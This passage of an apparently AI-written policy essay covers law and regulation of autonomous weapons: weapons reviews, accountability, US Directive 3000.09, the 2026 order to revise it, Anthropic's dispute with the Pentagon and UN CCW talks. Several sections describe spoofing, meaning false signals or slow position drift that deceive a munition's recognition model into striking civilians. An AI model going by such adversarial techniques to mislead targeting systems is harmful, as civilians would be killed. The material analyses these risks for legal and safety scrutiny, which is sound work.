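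It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine, which has no trust to betray. Suppose a munition holds fire when it detects raised hands. Soldiers raise their hands until it has flown past, then attack the troops behind it. The sensible reading is that they betrayed the people who programmed the weapon to respect surrender. Otherwise the rule against perfidy would protect fewer people as armies automated more, and designers would have a reason to make weapons ignore signs of surrender.

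A side that uses a lawful ruse still has duties towards the civilians it may endanger. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and protect the civilians under its control. Placing a dummy launcher beside a block of flats, knowing that it will draw missiles, is hard to reconcile with either article.

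What the sender of the false signal owed the bus passengers depends on what the sender knew. A transmitter that disturbs navigation across a region may affect munitions its crew never detects, so the crew could not have foreseen the harm to this bus. A crew that tracked the munition and could have diverted it over an empty marsh, but sent it over a busy road, fell far short of taking constant care. If the crew chose the road so that the munition would destroy the bus, there is a strong case that it attacked civilians with the enemy's weapon. Lawyers would still have to argue over whether a radio signal counts as an act of violence, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence.

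If one side breaks the law by sending false information, Article 51 still requires the other to meet its duties to civilians, so both states may be responsible for the same deaths.

### What a weapons review can establish

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Reviewers consider how an army normally expects to use the weapon, not every possible misuse. They must reject a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

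A weapon with a trained model is not impossible to review simply because its behavior changes with its inputs. If the model stays fixed after training, reviewers can examine the same version that soldiers will use. They can check the written rules that enforce the boundary, measure error rates in stated conditions, and feed the receiver false signals to see whether the munition breaks off its attack.

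They cannot test every combination. Suppose the weapon may operate in four kinds of terrain, in four seasons, by day and by night, and under five kinds of interference:

4 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 160 combinations

The roughly 3,000 error-free engagements calculated earlier for one set of conditions would become 480,000. Simulation can supply that many, but the results are useful only as far as the simulated pictures and signals resemble real ones. A review can therefore support a conditional approval, such as "lawful against tanks in open country, but not where anyone has reported spoofing". The condition helps only if the commander is told about it before launch.

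An enemy can also invent a new spoofing method after the review. A weapon that passes a test against a sudden three-kilometre jump in reported position may still fail against a slow drift.

Models that keep changing are harder to review. In the ICRC's view, a weapon whose software can change its own functioning after activation is likely to be indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can predict what it will attack. The ICRC also holds that a state must repeat the review whenever an update affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. The Cove reports ongoing debate about whether software that only recommends targets also needs a new review after retraining. If engineers retrain a recognition model overnight, as Project Maven's suppliers reportedly did in 2022, a full review each time is unrealistic. Requiring every new version to pass a fixed set of tests would at least catch known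 errors that had returned.

### Recklessness and the accountability gap

To prove a war crime, prosecutors must show a guilty state of mind as well as civilian deaths, and courts have differed on what state of mind is enough. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Stanislav Galić, that recklessly attacking civilians can count as attacking them wilfully. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have generally read the Rome Statute as requiring more than awareness of a risk.

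A commander who received the warning about spoofing and launched anyway was arguably reckless. Recklessness might be enough under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but probably not at the ICC unless it was virtually certain that a bus would be bombed. National courts could still consider manslaughter or neglect of duty. The same question of recklessness would arise over Minab if CNN is right that commanders approved strikes on targets whose records their own systems had flagged as outdated.

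Command responsibility only partly covers attacks made on false information. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, superiors must prevent and punish violations by the people under them. A munition is not a person and cannot commit a crime, so a commander cannot be guilty of failing to restrain it. But the doctrine would apply to a general who knew that subordinates were ignoring warnings about spoofing and let them continue.

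Critics of autonomous weapons see an accountability gap here, because civilians die and nobody had the state of mind that a crime requires. Pacholska accepts that military AI can complicate individual responsibility but denies that it raises any unique issue for state responsibility. Part of the supposed gap also exists with human crews. If everyone involved was careful, the attack on the bus was an accident under criminal law, and a human crew that had made the same reasonable mistake would not have been guilty either.

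The case is more troubling when several people were each slightly careless. The developer tested too few buses, the reviewer attached a vague condition, and a staff officer forwarded the spoofing report late. None of them was reckless, but together they made the strike likely. State responsibility suits this case because everyone except perhaps the developer acted for the state and their failures can be considered together.

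Someone still has to bring a claim and prove it. The munition destroyed its camera and memory when it hit the bus, and any log it transmitted records the attack as inside the approved square. If the attacking state shows that everyone acted reasonably and a court accepts the lenient reading, the families have no claim against it for a violation of IHL. They may have a claim against the state that sent the false signal, if they can identify it.

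## What states require of human judgement

After an attack like the one on the bus, the legal assessment depends mainly on whether people were careful. Before a weapon reaches the battlefield, states can also set rules on how engineers test it, who approves it, and what it must do when its information fails.

These rules are hard to apply when jamming cuts the radio link of the munition in the earlier examples. Suppose this happens twenty minutes into its hour, and the camera then detects a vehicle that matches the profile of an enemy army truck, but nobody can confirm that it is one.

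### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must allow a weapon's commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

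Human judgement in this sense covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who chose the area, the hour and the target category "army trucks" has exercised judgement over every attack that follows, even if nobody sees any of the trucks. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun with seven seconds to fire and a munition that can circle for an hour, but it also makes it hard to show that a particular weapon fails to meet the policy.

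Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its method when the first attempt fails, so testers need the freedom to invent new false signals after watching how the weapon reacts, rather than keep to a fixed list. The armed services must also make any AI in the weapon resilient to spoofing and adversarial attacks. A separate manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

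Before soldiers receive the weapon, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures. Project Maven's experience with snow in Ukraine shows why both are needed. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability.

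Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

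The example munition would need this review. An operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group, but a model of tank or truck is only a class of vehicle. If the operator specifies the model and the munition finds the vehicles that match it, the munition has selected the targets.

A new weapon like Patriot would normally be exempt from the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons target objects and not people. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, semi-autonomous weapons, and some non-lethal ones. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal review. The lack of time for a human decision is a good reason to let such weapons fire automatically, but a weaker reason to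 skip the senior review, which takes place years earlier. Weapons meant to target objects can also kill people, as in 2003, when Patriot was supposed to target missiles but killed three airmen.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A law for the 2026 financial year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. But if an enemy invents a new spoofing method and the army leaves the weapon unchanged, the directive provides only for monitoring and possibly more tests. The weapon stays approved in the meantime, even if the officials assumed that spoofing would cause sudden jumps and the enemy now uses a slow drift.

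### What the directive does not require

Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office when the 2023 version of the directive came out, told reporters, including one from Breaking Defense, that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive does not require human approval of each attack, a working radio link, or a minimum time for a decision. It also does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people, although these do not qualify for the exemptions for defensive weapons. It does not apply to mines, unarmed drones, or systems that are not weapons. If an unarmed reconnaissance drone sends a false track to a munition, the directive therefore covers the munition but not the drone.

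It is also hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it has used the directive or which weapons have gone through review. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the senior officials have ever rejected a weapon.

### The order to rewrite the directive

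President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and the department to review it every year after that. As of 4 December 2026, no revised text appeared to be public. One may still exist, because the law requires the department to tell the defence committees of Congress about a change within 30 days but does not require it to publish the change.

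The memorandum does not say which rules should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The failures of target recognisers in new terrain show how hard this standard would be to meet if the Pentagon enforced it. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that the update could radically change the American approach. That is possible, but the memorandum's wording would also fit a revision that kept most of the tests.

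Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an ally might respond to a serious accident by closing a base that American forces depend on, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. This danger has had little attention in the debate.

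In this case, an enemy could achieve more with a single false signal that sends a munition into an allied village than with a hundred decoys that protect its own trucks. Gallego asked the department to tell him by 26 June whether it had assessed this threat, how it would prevent friendly fire, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wrote before any new text existed, so he was objecting to the revision's deadline and aims rather than its contents.

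Another Pentagon document suggests where policy is heading. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI does so while people monitor it. It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

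A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even if that accurately describes current practice, the 2023 directive does not require the practice to continue.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. If the revision takes much longer, the people building the command will make many early decisions about equipment and training before they know the new rules.

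### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth told his department on 9 January 2026 to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

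Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. In later tests by Vals, general-purpose models regularly mistook civilians for targets, which supports his claim about reliability, although the scenarios were hypothetical.

The government's argument is mainly about who decides. The June memorandum requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. To justify the policy, the White House cites the chain of command from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission, and the need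 to protect soldiers.

Part of this argument is technically strong. If a supplier could switch off a model during a battle, a weapon could lose its information in one more way. An unannounced update would be almost as bad, because the Pentagon would have tested a version that soldiers no longer had.

"Any lawful use" does not address whether a model is reliable. A commander who reasonably trusts a model that turns out to be wrong can act lawfully and still hit a bus. The tests in Directive 3000.09 are meant to prevent that. If they are rigorous, a supplier's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms adds little, but if the Pentagon shortens them to speed up adoption, that refusal becomes one of the few remaining checks. It is a fragile check because the Pentagon can buy a model from a competitor that accepts its terms.

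As a supplier, Anthropic can see how its model fails across many tasks, but it cannot see classified test results or judge the danger of leaving a ship undefended. The Pentagon could use Anthropic's knowledge without giving the company a veto, for example by requiring it to disclose known failures before each senior review.

### Britain and China

British policy comes closer to a ban than American policy does. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The ministry considers weapons without such involvement unacceptable, whereas the American directive does not rule out any category of weapon.

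In practice the gap may be small. Britain accepts that human involvement can be either real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. The commander who chose the square, the hour and the category of target could therefore satisfy British policy too. "Context-appropriate" is also as open to argument as "appropriate".

China has proposed banning a much narrower group of weapons. Its papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover hardly any real weapons. It would not cover the munition in the example, which cannot be recalled after it loses its link, because the munition's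 model is fixed and its fuel runs out.

The fourth feature also limits what such a ban would add, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China's position lets it support a ban in principle while developing almost any autonomous weapon an army would want.

### The elements that states agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. These elements could form the basis of a future agreement but are not binding.

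The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. The drafts and delegates' statements show how the text developed, though the UN's transcripts are produced by speech-recognition software and may contain wording errors.

The elements first describe the weapons they cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, referred to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone that normally waits for an operator's approval is therefore covered if it can also choose and attack targets alone when its link fails, even if its makers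 meant that mode only as a fallback.

The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, so the two definitions of an autonomous weapon are largely the same.

The wording on the human role changed more. The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the day of adoption, delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". "Human" describes both judgement and control in the older phrase, but clearly describes only judgement in the newer one. A state could now argue that software supplies the control, by keeping the weapon inside a set area, and that a person supplies the judgement before launch. Whether that argument works depends on the measures the text lists to explain how people exercise control and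 judgement.

Turkey gave a permissive reading of the phrase a few hours before the group adopted its report. Its delegate said the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey's reading also allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. No other delegation spoke when the chair invited further comments, but silence late on the final day is weak evidence of agreement.

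The drafts' requirements for predictability also weakened. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for adequately predictable and reliable identification, selection and engagement of targets.

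On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, one change was to ensure instead that it can be understood. When he summarised the final version a week later, he likewise said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

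A weapon can be understandable without its commander understanding it. A manufacturer can make it understandable by writing a good manual, even if the commander never reads it. Patriot's modes were understandable, but the director in charge near Karbala did not know or remember the current one.

The July draft also weakened the limits on targets. Earlier drafts had confined autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and the ICRC asked the group to restore that restriction. The chair also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in it because it sounds like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

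Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still called the result a solid basis for negotiations. That judgement is fair if the aim is a treaty that military powers might join, because those powers accepted the description of the weapons and the need for some human role.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group passed its elements to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November. The main question was whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

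In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that Brazil, Austria and five others formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

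Russia had explained its view at the preparatory meeting in September, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate accepted that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that human control is important. But he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

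The United States similarly argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce accidental harm to civilians. This is plausible for a weapon whose sensors work and whose surroundings resemble its test conditions. It does not apply to a weapon that has been deceived, because greater accuracy would only help it hit the wrong object.

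Britain and China took positions between the two extremes at the September meeting. Britain wanted a new mandate that would keep the consensus and rest on existing humanitarian law. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Neither called for a binding treaty in its statement.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be:

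1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

With three known opponents, the proposal had almost no chance. Some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, but the conference did not commit to making it one.

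*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Nakamitsu has a point, because the previous group only had to formulate elements, while the next one has to produce an instrument. But the states that refused to negotiate in November can refuse a binding protocol in 2028 under the same rule.

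Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. That would remove the veto and allow a much stricter text. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the mine treaty. Russia told the September meeting that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive.

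### A weapon that loses its link and cannot confirm its target

The example of the munition with the broken link shows how much these positions differ in practice. The table assumes that the munition's commander authorised it to attack without further approval.

| Rule or position | What the munition would have to do |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Break off if it cannot keep within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended; otherwise it may attack |
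| British policy | Possibly nothing more, if limits set before launch count as enough human involvement |
| China's five features | Nothing, because the munition does not have all five |
| Russia's position | Whatever Russia or another owner decides for its own weapons |
| UN elements, as Turkey reads them | Stay within limits that a person authorised beforehand |
| The ICRC's proposed additions | Attack only objects that are military by nature, and never use a target profile that represents people |

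None of these requirements clearly makes a lost link or a lack of confirmation a reason to hold fire. They mostly regulate what people decide before launch, but the problem arises afterwards.

The American directive comes closest, because it provides for breaking off an attack when the weapon cannot stay within its limits. Losing its position therefore matters more than losing its radio link. If the munition has lost its position, it cannot determine whether the vehicle is inside the square, and it should break off. If it has lost only the radio link, it can still stay within the time and area limits, and it has to hold fire only if the commander made confirmation one of the limits.

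The June memorandum could prove stricter than the directive it orders the Pentagon to revise. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition without a communications link. A strict reading would therefore rule out sending one to search for targets where the link is likely to fail, and armies want autonomy most in those places. The Pentagon is more likely to adopt a looser reading, in which a weapon is controllable if it was built with a link that normally works.

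The ICRC's additions would reduce the harm from a wrong decision but not eliminate it. They would keep the munition from searching for people, or from attacking a bus on the grounds that soldiers had used it that morning. But an army truck plausibly counts as military by nature, so the munition could still attack one that was carrying wounded soldiers, or a bus that its recogniser had mistaken for an army truck. The ICRC relies on other duties to prevent such attacks, above all the user's duty to make sure before launch that every possible strike will be lawful. For this munition, that would mean planning from the start for the loss of the link.

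A more direct rule would make Burak Oktenli's proposal, described earlier, compulsory. Each weapon would have a list of the evidence it needs for an attack, and would lose permission to fire if any item on the list failed. Engineers can test such a rule by jamming the link and recording what the weapon does, but they cannot test "appropriate levels of human judgment" this way.

States would still disagree about what belongs on the list. It could include an operator's confirmation for a munition over a public road, but not for a ship's gun, which would let a missile through if it waited for confirmation over a broken link. Negotiators could add a separate provision, like the one in the American directive's rules on senior review, for supervised weapons that defend against fast attacks by firing at objects such as missiles. They would then have to decide how narrow to make it, since an army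 could describe many weapons as defensive, including drones that patrol a road to protect the base at the end of it.
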